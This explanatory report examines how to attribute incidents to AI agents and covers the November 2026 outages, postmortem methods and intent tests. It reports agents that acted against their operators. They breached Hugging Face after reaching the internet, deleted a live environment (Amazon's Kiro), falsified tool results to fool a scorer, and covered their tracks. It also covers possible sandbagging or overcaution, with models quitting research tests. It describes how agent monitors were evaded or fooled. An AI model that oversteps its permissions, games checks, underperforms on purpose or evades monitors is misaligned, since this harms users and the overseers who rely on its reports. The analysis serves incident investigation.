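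### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have raised the alarm in time?

After the incident, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI claims that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it does not describe a test of this claim.

The timeline at least allows this. Agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so the alert would have had to come before 04:38 on July 10, which was five hours before an agent found the credentials that made the breach possible. The monitor would therefore have had to react to earlier behaviour. There was plenty of it, since agents had reached the internet just after midnight on July 8 and started the main message board that evening.

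The number of agents would also have made it easier for a monitor to catch at least one. Within three hours of the first message on that board, 53 agents had posted on it. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each agent, and those chances were independent, it would have had a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵³) of catching at least one. In practice, most of the agents used the same model and behaved similarly, so a monitor that missed one might have missed them all. But the agents often described what they were doing explicitly in their reasoning, and METR found little sign that they were trying to hide it from people. OpenAI also ran a related system, which reviews risky actions before they happen, on some of the transcripts. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

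So an early alert is plausible. It is harder to judge how good the monitor is, because OpenAI improved its ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, and a detector will usually do well on the case its designers learned from. The number of false alarms also matters, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

To test the claim, someone who did not help tune the monitor could feed it the stored transcripts in chronological order, mixed with harmless runs from the same days. The tester should report when the first correct alert came and how many false alerts came before it.

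A timely alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Responders received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and correctly identified the test and the message board, but the run continued. Under its new procedure, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may do more to prevent another intrusion than the extra day of warning.

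## Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

Several large American services failed within six days in November 2026. No public evidence shows that an AI agent's action caused any of these failures, but AI may have contributed to the bank outages indirectly, by finding security flaws that people then hurried to fix. Many people guessed that AI was to blame, but the public mostly had brief statements to go on, whereas investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had detailed logs and transcripts.

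### What failed

Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, collected the early explanations:

| Organisation | Date | What failed | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 12–13 | Email, for nearly a day | A months-old bug, more traffic and fewer working servers |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | November 13 | Aircraft communications and radar data | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
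| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | Some banking services | An internal software bug |
| United Airlines | November 16 | Pilots' applications, for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 17 | An internal network for classified information | A technical problem, not specified |

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Apple had outages around the same time.

Microsoft has since explained its failure in the most detail. In July it installed an update on its gateway servers, which connect users to email and other services. Under heavy load, the update could make a server run out of processing power and memory. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that load tests missed the defect because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where it was less severe. The update then ran without trouble for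 over three months.

By November 12, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateway, and some servers were out of use. When North American traffic peaked, servers froze. Their traffic moved to healthy servers, which froze too, and within two hours over 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes couldn't quickly reverse one that was months old.

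Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated fault from the day before. A loss of that size would give each remaining server about 16% more traffic. The final version, *Post Incident Report* (2026), instead attributes the loss to planned maintenance. It also says that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the daily peak would not have caused a disruption without the defect. If that is right, the July update passes the but-for test.

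The FAA's outage began in El Dorado, Arkansas. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the cause was installing a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line (Scripps News, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). This set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). The FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Deutscher reports over 12,000 cancellations, while Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026) reports nearly 20,000.

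Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also named inadequate network monitoring as a contributing factor, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. The router, the faulty line and the poor monitoring could all be but-for causes, and none of them is an AI agent or a hurried security fix.

### The competing explanations

Officials rejected the idea of a cyberattack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain that it wasn't one, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. The detailed explanations of the Microsoft and FAA outages leave little that an attacker could have done, but outsiders have to rely much more on the word of the people in charge for the outages at United and the NSA.

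Mullin had also suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing. This is possible in principle, but he named no faulty AI-written code. Microsoft denied that AI caused its outage, according to Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*. As with Amazon's denials, what this rules out depends on which question the company was answering. If an agent had written the July update, it would have helped cause the failure, even though nobody noticed for months.

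A more specific theory is that the outages were caused by rushed patches, which are software updates that fix flaws. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, and attackers can use similar models, so organisations feel pressure to patch quickly. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Washington Sun report that cites three people familiar with private talks. They said Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that such fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems.

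*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner likewise linked botched patches to the bank and NSA outages. Warner is the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee and may have heard this in the same talks, so the two reports may not be independent. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed AI-related security patching for recent banking glitches on November 24. A named executive of an affected bank is a better source than an anonymous one, although security patching is a more comfortable explanation for a bank than bad software.

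Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring company Honeycomb told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. She described them as cascading failures, a decades-old problem that had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". Her description fits the Microsoft and FAA outages well. But a cascade only explains how a small fault becomes a large outage, and at a bank, a patch could have caused the initial fault.

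### Was there a cluster to explain?

Part of the case against AI was that so many services failed at once. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly six million US reports in the seven days to November 16. That was the highest weekly total in a year, but a yearly high doesn't by itself show that anything unusual happened. The total also depends heavily on which services fail. Microsoft's email service has 450 million users, so one outage there can produce more reports than dozens of outages at smaller companies.

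Walker reports that Downdetector counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. If outages happen independently at an average rate of five a month, the chance of three or fewer is

e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2 + 5³/6) ≈ 27%

So the month was a little quieter than usual, but not remarkably so.

Major outages can cluster in one week even when the month as a whole is quiet. At the same average rate, a given week would have three or more major outages about 11% of the time, or roughly six weeks a year. Even if all three of the month's major outages fell in the same week, chance would be enough to explain it.

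Real outages aren't fully independent, which makes crowded weeks even more common. Chase's bug delayed transactions involving other banks, so customers of several banks could have noticed a single fault. Earlier clusters also make November look less unusual. In January, Microsoft alone had an Azure outage, a Copilot problem, problems accessing Teams and Outlook, and then the long failure that CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026) describes.

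Journalists and readers also look harder for outages once a few have made the news. United's problem lasted half an hour and affected fewer than 150 flights. In an ordinary week, few people would have grouped it with a nationwide ground stop. To test for a cluster properly, someone would have to decide what counts as an outage before looking at the week, then apply the same rule to earlier weeks.

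Downdetector's counts leave out failures on classified networks, which the public can't report, and the NSA's failure came a day after the record week ended. A simple count of major outages also gives a short interruption the same weight as a day without email. Above all, it doesn't show what caused any of the outages.

The low count is some evidence against a dramatic version of the patch theory. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. Suppose that patches used to cause one major outage in ten, and that eight times as many fixes now cause eight times as many outages. The expected number of major outages would rise from 5 a month to 8.5, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 3%. However, the one-in-ten figure is invented, and the "typical five" may include months when organisations were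 already patching more. Patches could also be causing many small outages that the count leaves out.

### From a flaw to an outage

The patch theory explains a particular outage only if three things are true. First, AI found the flaw or made it more urgent to fix. Second, because of that, people installed a patch that they would otherwise have installed later, more carefully or not at all. Third, the patch, or the way they installed it, broke the service. The but-for test applies to each link.

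**Would the flaw have come to light without AI?** If AI explains the whole rise in Microsoft's monthly fixes, about 1,230 of October's 1,400 fixes, or 88%, depended on AI. This is an upper estimate, because other things may have changed during the year. For a single flaw, investigators could check who reported it and how they found it. Even if a person found the flaw, AI could still have contributed to the outage if the bank rushed the fix because attackers now have AI.

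**Would people have installed the patch the same way without AI?** Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. This is good evidence that AI changed how much patching the bank did, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a test before a particular patch. To establish that, investigators need the bank's patch records, showing when it learned of the flaw, when it installed the fix, which tests it would normally run and which it ran.

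At a bank with 4,000 people working on patches, an outage soon after a patch is weak evidence that the patch caused it. To tell whether it did, investigators would need the results of a rollback or a comparison with unpatched servers.

A causal chain can be unlikely even when each of its links is more likely than not. Suppose investigators put the probabilities of three links at 88%, 70% and 60%, with each figure assuming that the earlier links hold. The probability of the whole chain is then only 37%.

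For Microsoft, the theory's second link is weak because a rush to patch in November can't explain a defect that arrived in July. The theory could still apply if the July update was an urgent fix for a flaw that AI had found, or if the planned maintenance in November consisted of installing such fixes. Investigators would need to know the purpose of both the update and the maintenance. For the FAA, they would need to show that AI-found flaws led the agency to install the router, and Bedford's explanation gives no reason to believe that they did.

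### Volume or haste?

More patching could cause more outages because organisations install many more patches with the same care, or because they test each one less. Failure rates per patch would help to distinguish these two causes.

Suppose one fix in 10,000 causes an outage. A company that installs 170 fixes a month would have an outage about every five years. At 1,400 a month, it would have one about every seven months, even with equally careful testing. If haste also doubled the failure rate, it would have one about every three and a half months. The published figures give only the number of flaws that Microsoft fixed, not how many patches companies installed or how many of those failed. One update can also fix hundreds of flaws, so researchers would have to consistently count either flaws or updates before and after the increase.

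They could also compare organisations that patched quickly with slower ones. Suppose 20 banks installed a set of fixes within three days and four of them had outages, while 20 others took a month and only one did. If speed made no difference, chance alone would still put at least four of the five outages among the fast banks 17% of the time. The fast banks might also be larger, with more complicated systems and more customers to notice a failure. Comparing each bank's outage rate with its own earlier rate would help, and so would including more banks.

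A bank that patches more slowly also leaves its flaws open for longer. In Forlini's article, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. A hurried patch can therefore be a but-for cause of an outage and still have been a reasonable risk. To judge whether banks are patching too fast, researchers would have to count the break-ins that quick patching prevents as well as the outages it causes.

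### What it means to say that AI played a role

The bridge also helps explain AI's part. If an inspector finds a crack and the city closes the bridge at rush hour, the traffic jam would not have happened without the inspector's report. But the inspector didn't close the bridge, and the city could have waited until night. Similarly, if an AI model correctly reported a flaw and a bank's staff took the payment system down while fixing it, AI played a role in the outage, but the staff's action broke the system.

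AI may also have been more closely involved. Forlini asks whether the tools overstated how serious the flaws were, or recommended many changes that people approved without proper checks. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." If either happened, bad advice from an AI system could be one of the causes, even though a person made the change.

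Moynihan's explanation leaves unclear how directly AI was involved, because "AI patching" could mean patches that AI made necessary or patches that AI installed. If an agent installed the patch that broke a bank's service, the agent's action was a cause, and the bank would have reason to limit what its agents can change on live systems. If the bank's staff installed the patch by hand, restricting agents wouldn't help prevent the next outage, and the bank would do better to test patches more thoroughly and install fewer at once.

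## How should a postmortem describe an agent's part?

When a bank's chief executive blames "AI patching" for an outage, outsiders can't tell whether an agent installed the patch or only found the flaw. The bank's own staff should settle that in a postmortem, the report engineers write about an incident after restoring service. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's reliability handbook, lists what a postmortem contains: the incident and its impact, what people did to resolve it, its root causes, and follow-up actions to prevent a recurrence.

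Google's teams decide in advance which incidents need a postmortem. Common triggers include data loss, a rollback by an engineer, a slow recovery, a monitoring failure, and downtime above some threshold. The shop's Friday outage would easily qualify. The payment company's shorter timeout might never qualify, even though it makes 8,640 more payments fail each day, because no single hour looks bad. To catch diffuse harm, the company would need a trigger based on a running total, such as 50,000 more failed payments than expected since a change, which the timeout would reach in six days.

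### Why engineers stopped assigning blame

John Allspaw made the case for "blameless" postmortems in an essay for the online marketplace Etsy (2013). Investigators need the engineer closest to a failure to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they expected and assumed. Often nobody else knows these things. An engineer who expects punishment will leave some of them out. Managers then learn less about how people really do the work, faults stay hidden, and another failure becomes more likely.

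Allspaw assumes that the action made sense to the engineer at the time, since otherwise the engineer would not have taken it. "Human error" is therefore where an investigation starts, and the postmortem has to explain why the action seemed like a good idea. The engineer still has some responsibility, because Etsy expects them to help design the repair.

In its handbook, Google tells postmortem writers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. One engineer, whose release brought down a critical service for four minutes, rolled it back immediately and even received two bonuses from colleagues and an ovation at a company meeting. The assumption of good intentions and sound decisions will occasionally be false, but a company probably loses more by frightening many honest engineers than by being too kind to a careless one.

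### The dispute over "root cause"

The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that looking for a root cause is a mistake. Hospitals, power stations and similar systems have so many layers of defence, he says, that an accident requires several small faults at once, each necessary but not enough on its own. Cook says that picking out one of them as the cause reflects a social need to blame something specific rather than a technical understanding of the failure.

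This fits the plain version of the shop's outage, which took both the agent's change and the sale, but not the version with the live stock counter. There, either the counter or the cache change was enough to cause the outage during the sale, so neither was necessary. Cook's argument also shows more convincingly that failures rarely have *one* root cause than that investigators should stop naming causes. Google's handbook allows for several root causes. Its sample postmortem, reproduced in Medrano Llama (2022), covers a fictional 66-minute failure of a Shakespeare search service and lists a combination of exceptionally high load and a resource leak under "Root Causes".

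The usual reply to Cook is that naming a cause gets something fixed. A postmortem that lists fifteen contributing factors without prioritizing them may produce fifteen action items that nobody owns. Google's reviewers ask whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep" and whether the action plan is appropriate, which at least forces the author to commit to a cause and a plan. Companies may also not be free to drop the term "root cause". Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of incidents, although the EU had not said how to carry it out.

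Cook's second objection is that the fixes often don't help. They tend to block the last action before the accident, but an identical accident was already very unlikely because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing. The new barrier also makes the system more complicated.

This argument is less convincing when an agent took the last action. Suppose an agent overlooks the effect on a shared database in one of every thousand settings changes. At 180 changes a day, it will do so about every five and a half days. The surrounding conditions will differ each time, as Cook says, but the same oversight will keep contributing, so removing it would be worthwhile.

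### Why did each safeguard fail?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed CAST, a method for investigating accidents that covers more than the last action. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* explains that investigators begin with the physical events and ask which controls should have prevented them. For each person or organisation involved in those controls, investigators record their safety responsibilities, their unsafe actions, their mistaken beliefs, and the circumstances that made their behaviour reasonable.

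The course works through the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short, believing they were on runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. A report could call this pilot error and stop there.

The two runways looked very similar from where the crew stopped, and it was dark. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the crew's chart didn't show the new one. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline's internal process left it out of the flight papers. The wrong runway was unlit, but this didn't warn the crew because they had the impression that lights were out all over the airport. The controller, who was short of sleep, cleared them for take-off while they were waiting at the wrong runway. The controller was also doing two jobs alone, because managers had asked for a second controller only verbally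 and treated the request as a preference. The airport authority had passed its last three federal inspections and took that to mean it was safe enough.

The same method, with a few more invented details, gives this for the shop:

| Part of the system | Responsibility | What went wrong | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Fix stale prices without harming other services | Cut the expiry time without estimating database load | Its instructions mentioned only prices |
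| Approval process | Catch risky changes | Let the change through without review | Engineers had classed cache settings as low-risk |
| Database alarm | Warn when spare capacity is low | Didn't sound at 80% | Engineers had set it to 90% to avoid false alarms |
| Sales team | Warn engineers of busy periods | Told nobody about Friday | Earlier sales had gone smoothly |

An investigator who stopped at the first row would rewrite the agent's instructions but leave the other three problems in place for the next agent or engineer.

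CAST's weakness is that it doesn't rank its rows by importance. The Comair analysis extends up through the chart publisher and several offices of the aviation regulator, and identifies a mistaken belief at nearly every one. Counterfactual estimates can help rank the rows. An alarm at 75% would have sounded within minutes of the agent's change, four days before the sale. A warning from the sales team would have helped only if an engineer had then worked out what 30% more traffic would do.

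### Hindsight

An 80% load that may have looked like nothing on Monday looks like an obvious warning once people know what happened on Friday. Cook calls this hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents, because knowing the outcome makes the events that led to it seem more noticeable than they were. He adds that every action is a gamble, and that people call it bad only when it fails.

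Suppose changes had pushed the database to around 80% load forty times before, and checkout kept working every time. An engineer who saw the load on Monday could reasonably have estimated the risk of failure at a few percent. An investigator who looks only at the forty-first case is tempted to conclude that anyone should have foreseen the failure.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is a better protection against this than telling investigators to be careful, which probably does little. The shop could take ten settings changes from that week, including the agent's cache change, and give reviewers only the information available when each was made. If they approve the cache change as readily as the other nine, requiring review is not much of a remedy. The shop may struggle to find an engineer who hasn't heard about Friday, but it could use a fresh run of an AI model as a reviewer, as long as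 the instructions don't mention what happened. It would still need to test the model on harmless changes, since the AI judges in Du and Chen's experiments blamed someone even when no one was at fault.

### When the actor is an agent

Most of the reasons for keeping postmortems blameless don't apply to an AI agent. It has no job to lose, and investigators can usually read its transcript without its cooperation. If it tends to ignore shared databases, leaving that out of the postmortem protects nobody and lets the tendency continue.

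Replaying Monday's task many times, which is impossible with a person, can also show whether the agent's choice was rare or common. If 120 of 300 runs choose a harmful setting, the agent will do it again next week. If none do, the true rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to ten bad changes in a thousand similar tasks.

Unlike an engineer, an agent that has brought down checkout won't remember it unless somebody changes its instructions, its stored notes or the model itself. The principle in Google's handbook that you can't "fix" people but can fix the systems around them only partly applies to agents. The shop can change an agent's instructions and permissions, but usually only the developer can change its training, so a finding about the model's tendencies has to reach the developer to be of much use.

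Even a tendency may not have a single cause. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused this in combination. This is Cook's argument applied to the inside of a model.

Google's presumption of good intentions shouldn't extend to agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and that in some of them the agents also tried to cover their tracks. An agent's account of its reasons therefore needs to be checked against other records. But a postmortem shouldn't presume bad intentions either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action isn't enough to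 show that a model is misaligned, and that when researchers have looked into worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

The blame cycle that Allspaw described may still have a parallel in AI, since penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour, which leaves investigators with less evidence for the next postmortem.

The people who work with the agent still need a blameless process. An engineer who expects trouble for letting an agent edit live settings may not mention it. "The agent did it" can also become a convenient replacement for "human error", since the agent won't object. Like "human error", it leaves out who gave the agent permission, what information the agent had, and why nothing stopped it.

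### Amazon's disputed incidents

Amazon wrote an internal report on the December 2025 outage, but according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, it never published it. The press reports and Amazon's public statements mostly answer different questions:

| Question | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What did Kiro do? | It deleted and rebuilt a system that customers used | The published statement doesn't say |
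| What made that possible? | Engineers let it work without human intervention | A misconfigured role gave an engineer excessive permissions |
| How bad was it? | A 13-hour interruption | One service in one region, with no customer inquiries and no duration given |
| Could it have happened without AI? | Not addressed | Yes, with any developer tool or by hand |

In Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026), Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* describes a second safeguard, which requires several people to approve major changes. It wasn't triggered because Kiro had inherited the engineer's permissions.

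So at least two controls should have prevented the deletion, and "misconfigured access controls" explains only why the second failed. The first may have failed because Kiro asked to delete the environment and an engineer agreed, in which case "user error" fairly describes much of what happened. Or somebody may have switched off the requests for permission, and Kiro chose deletion without anyone seeing the choice. A senior employee's remark that the outages were "entirely foreseeable", which GeekWire quotes from the Financial Times, fits the second explanation somewhat better. The transcript would quickly show which explanation is right.

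In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon calls the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That distinction is hard to defend if the sources are right that Kiro chose to delete a live environment, because an agent's autonomy matters most when its permissions are too broad. A good postmortem would also report how often Kiro makes the same choice when given the same task again. If it does so half the time, mandatory peer review leaves a much larger problem unfixed.

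The two sides do contradict each other on one point, which is what part of Amazon had a second outage involving AI tools. After the Financial Times reported the outage, Amazon called the claim that it affected Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. The newspaper had already reported Amazon's position that no "customer-facing AWS service" was affected. Amazon hadn't denied that there was an outage.

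The retail outages of March 2026 were more serious. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several severe failures in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept millions of customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts. Amazon said the failures were separate and that none involved AI-written code. In the one incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

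Amazon called the cause of this incident "unrelated to AI", but its own description includes four factors: the old wiki page, the tool's inference, the engineer's decision to trust it, and systems that let one mistake spread too widely. If the engineer would have done something harmless without the advice, then the advice was a but-for cause of the harm. Amazon may have meant that the last factor is the one to repair, which is a reasonable opinion about priorities but doesn't justify saying that AI had nothing to do with the incident.

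Wharton makes the opposite mistake by attributing the bad advice to a basic inability of language models to understand cause and effect. A new employee who read the same outdated page might have given the same advice. Amazon could test this by giving the tool a corrected page to see whether the bad advice disappears, then showing the old page to engineers who don't know the system to see whether they give the same advice. Amazon also hasn't said that the incident with the AI tool was the six-hour one, so nobody should cite those six hours as damage done by AI.

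Wharton reports that Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements are false. The company's written rules for that month would show which account is correct.

### A finding for the shop

Much of this confusion comes from trying to fit a finding into two or three words. A useful finding about the shop's outage needs about 200:

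- **Action:** On Monday at 10:00, a run of the price agent, working for Marta, cut the price cache's expiry time from 60 minutes to 5 (configuration version 418).
- **Mechanism:** Product pages then queried the database more often, and its load rose from 60% to 80%. On Friday at 18:00, a sale raised traffic by 30%, which took demand above the database's capacity. Checkout uses the same database and began to fail about a minute later.
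- **Other factors:** The sale, the size of the database, an alarm set at 90%, and permission to change live cache settings without review. The retry rule explains why checkout stayed down after the rush, but not why it failed.
- **Evidence:** The transcript and configuration history agree on the change. Query counts show that product pages produced the extra load. The German site held the same sale with the old setting and stayed up at 78%.
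- **Confidence:** Over 99% that the agent made the change, and about 95% that checkout would have survived the sale with the old setting. Most of the doubt is about whether the German site is a fair comparison.
- **What would change the conclusion:** Logs showing that traffic rose by 70% and not 30%, since the old setting would then have failed too. A copy of the shop that fails under Friday's recorded traffic even with the old setting would have the same effect.

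The two confidence figures are separate because a reader could accept the first and dispute the second. The finding does not cover whether the agent broke a rule or meant harm, and each of those claims needs its own evidence. The last item may be the most valuable, because a sceptical colleague can see from it what to check.

The follow-up actions deserve as much thought as the finding. The settings tool could estimate the database load at the busiest expected hour and ask for a review only when the estimate exceeds, say, 85%. This would take less reviewing time than requiring an engineer to approve every change an agent makes to a live setting. Cook's warning about remedies applies to that requirement. With 180 such changes a day and five minutes for each, engineers would spend 15 hours a day reviewing, and by the second week they would be approving changes without reading them.

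### Who should investigate?

Amazon investigated an outage that reportedly involved a product it sells. METR has proposed that outsiders investigate the most serious incidents. METR's *Updates* (2026) dates the proposal to July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. Investigators would ask what motivated the agents, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to the training that reinforced it, and judge whether the developer's planned fix addresses that cause.

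This requires much more than a set of logs. METR's list includes running the models involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar episodes. The most thorough version would be to retrain the model without parts of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would apply the but-for test to the training data, but it would be extremely expensive for a large model.

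There is decent evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but that monitoring the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

The objections are serious, though. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a company with a dangerous fault can't wait that long to fix it. METR proposes publishing a narrower set of basic facts first. Giving investigators access to models and training data also puts trade secrets at risk and gives thieves another place to steal from. METR also has a stake in this, since it raised around $71 million in commitments this year, partly to investigate AI incidents.

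The hardest problem is that a reviewer who needs the company's permission can't be fully independent. OpenAI set the limits of the Hugging Face review. Because the reviewers had no access to the research model, they could hardly test how far its agents would have gone. Senator Richard Blumenthal has since asked OpenAI about its restrictions on independent investigators (midian182, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, TechSpot).

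Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI conclude that permission shouldn't be necessary. They argue, as summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents. They propose an agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence. To protect developers, the agency would investigate only after defined triggers, limit each investigation to the incident, and keep some information confidential.

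A legal power to demand documents could make employees fear lawsuits and stop speaking openly, which is the problem blameless postmortems were meant to solve. American aviation deals with this partly by keeping the board's reports out of civil trials for damages. An AI agency would need a similar rule. It would also need a high threshold for opening investigations, so that minor faults, such as a wrong cache setting at an online shop, don't lead to a federal inquiry. For incidents like Amazon's in December, publishing the internal report would achieve most of what an outside inquiry could.

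The law already requires some companies to report incidents before anyone has proved the cause. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", once a causal link is reasonably likely. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules to December 2027 or later, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, but the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, which is far more than an ordinary outage causes. For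 compensation, the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. People who sue must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the company can then try to rebut it. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so the shop could not use it to recover Friday's sales.

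## Can deliberate sabotage be told apart from an accident?

The finding on the shop's outage doesn't establish whether the agent meant to break checkout. Investigators can sometimes determine intent, but rarely from the damage alone. They need to know what information the agent had when it acted, and how it behaves when someone changes that information. Even then, they may conclude that the harm was neither an accident nor sabotage.

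### One change, four explanations

At least four stories fit the agent's decision to cut the cache's expiry time from 60 minutes to 5:

- **Error:** The agent was trying to keep prices fresh and overlooked the load on the database.
- **Bad instruction:** A manager had told it that no price may ever be more than five minutes old.
- **Manipulation:** An outsider had planted text in a customer complaint telling the agent to choose 5 minutes, and the agent obeyed.
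- **Intent:** The agent chose 5 minutes because that would make checkout fail.

All four would leave the same configuration history and telemetry. The but-for test can't separate them either, because they differ only in what led to the change.

A complete transcript would usually reveal a bad instruction or planted text. Error and intent are harder to tell apart because the same inputs can lead to either. One useful way to separate them is to ask what the agent would have done if the change had been harmless. Engineers could rerun Monday's task with a note that the database has ten times the capacity it needs. An agent that was only trying to keep prices fresh should still choose about 5 minutes, while one that was trying to break checkout would no longer have a reason to choose it.

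The intent may also belong to someone other than the agent, such as its developer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic withdrew a policy that had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage".

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that similar complaints returned in November, covering a range of uses. Anthropic attributed some of them to overcaution, according to Levytam's *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (2026). Kowalski's *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (2026) adds that, by Anthropic's own figures, its model Mythos 5.2 quit 63% of research tests without running an experiment. A user who gets no experiment can't tell whether the model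 gave up too early or held back on purpose.

### Signs of intent and their innocent explanations

The most direct evidence is the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted. If the agent worked out on Monday that the sale would overload the database and chose 5 minutes for that reason, few people would call the outage an accident. But if the transcript contains the calculation without the motive, the agent may have been listing risks and wrongly judged this one acceptable.

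Concealment, such as a misleading summary of a change, suggests that the agent was trying to avoid detection. However, summaries often leave things out by accident, and an agent may hide a shortcut just to get its work accepted. The OpenAI agents that falsified tool results were trying to fool an automated scorer. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that there were rare cases of active obfuscation by earlier versions. Hiding how a task was completed is a problem, but it is different from trying to make the task fail.

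Harm may also be concentrated on particular targets. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes affect security code, but 12 of its 40 defects are there. If defects were equally likely in every change, we would expect four, and the chance of 12 or more would be under one in 2,000. But security code may be harder to get right. If everyone makes mistakes there three times as often, we would expect ten of the 40, and 12 would be unremarkable. The right comparison is therefore between the agent and other agents and people working on the same code.

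Another sign of sabotage is that an agent does less harm when it expects somebody to review its work. A careless agent might do the same, since it can infer from the mention of a review that the task matters. Checking which mistakes become rarer can help distinguish the two, because extra care should reduce all sorts of mistakes, including trivial ones, while a saboteur would mainly need to stop the harmful ones.

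Finally, the agent may make the same harmful choice across many reruns. That rules out a fluke but not a misunderstanding, which can also recur. If the agent doesn't know that checkout uses the same database as the product pages, it will overlook checkout every time. Engineers can test for this by giving it the missing fact and running the task again. If harmful choices fall from 40% of runs to 2%, ignorance explains most of them. If they stay at 40%, the agent either intends the harm or gives it too little weight.

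### A run that was neither accident nor sabotage

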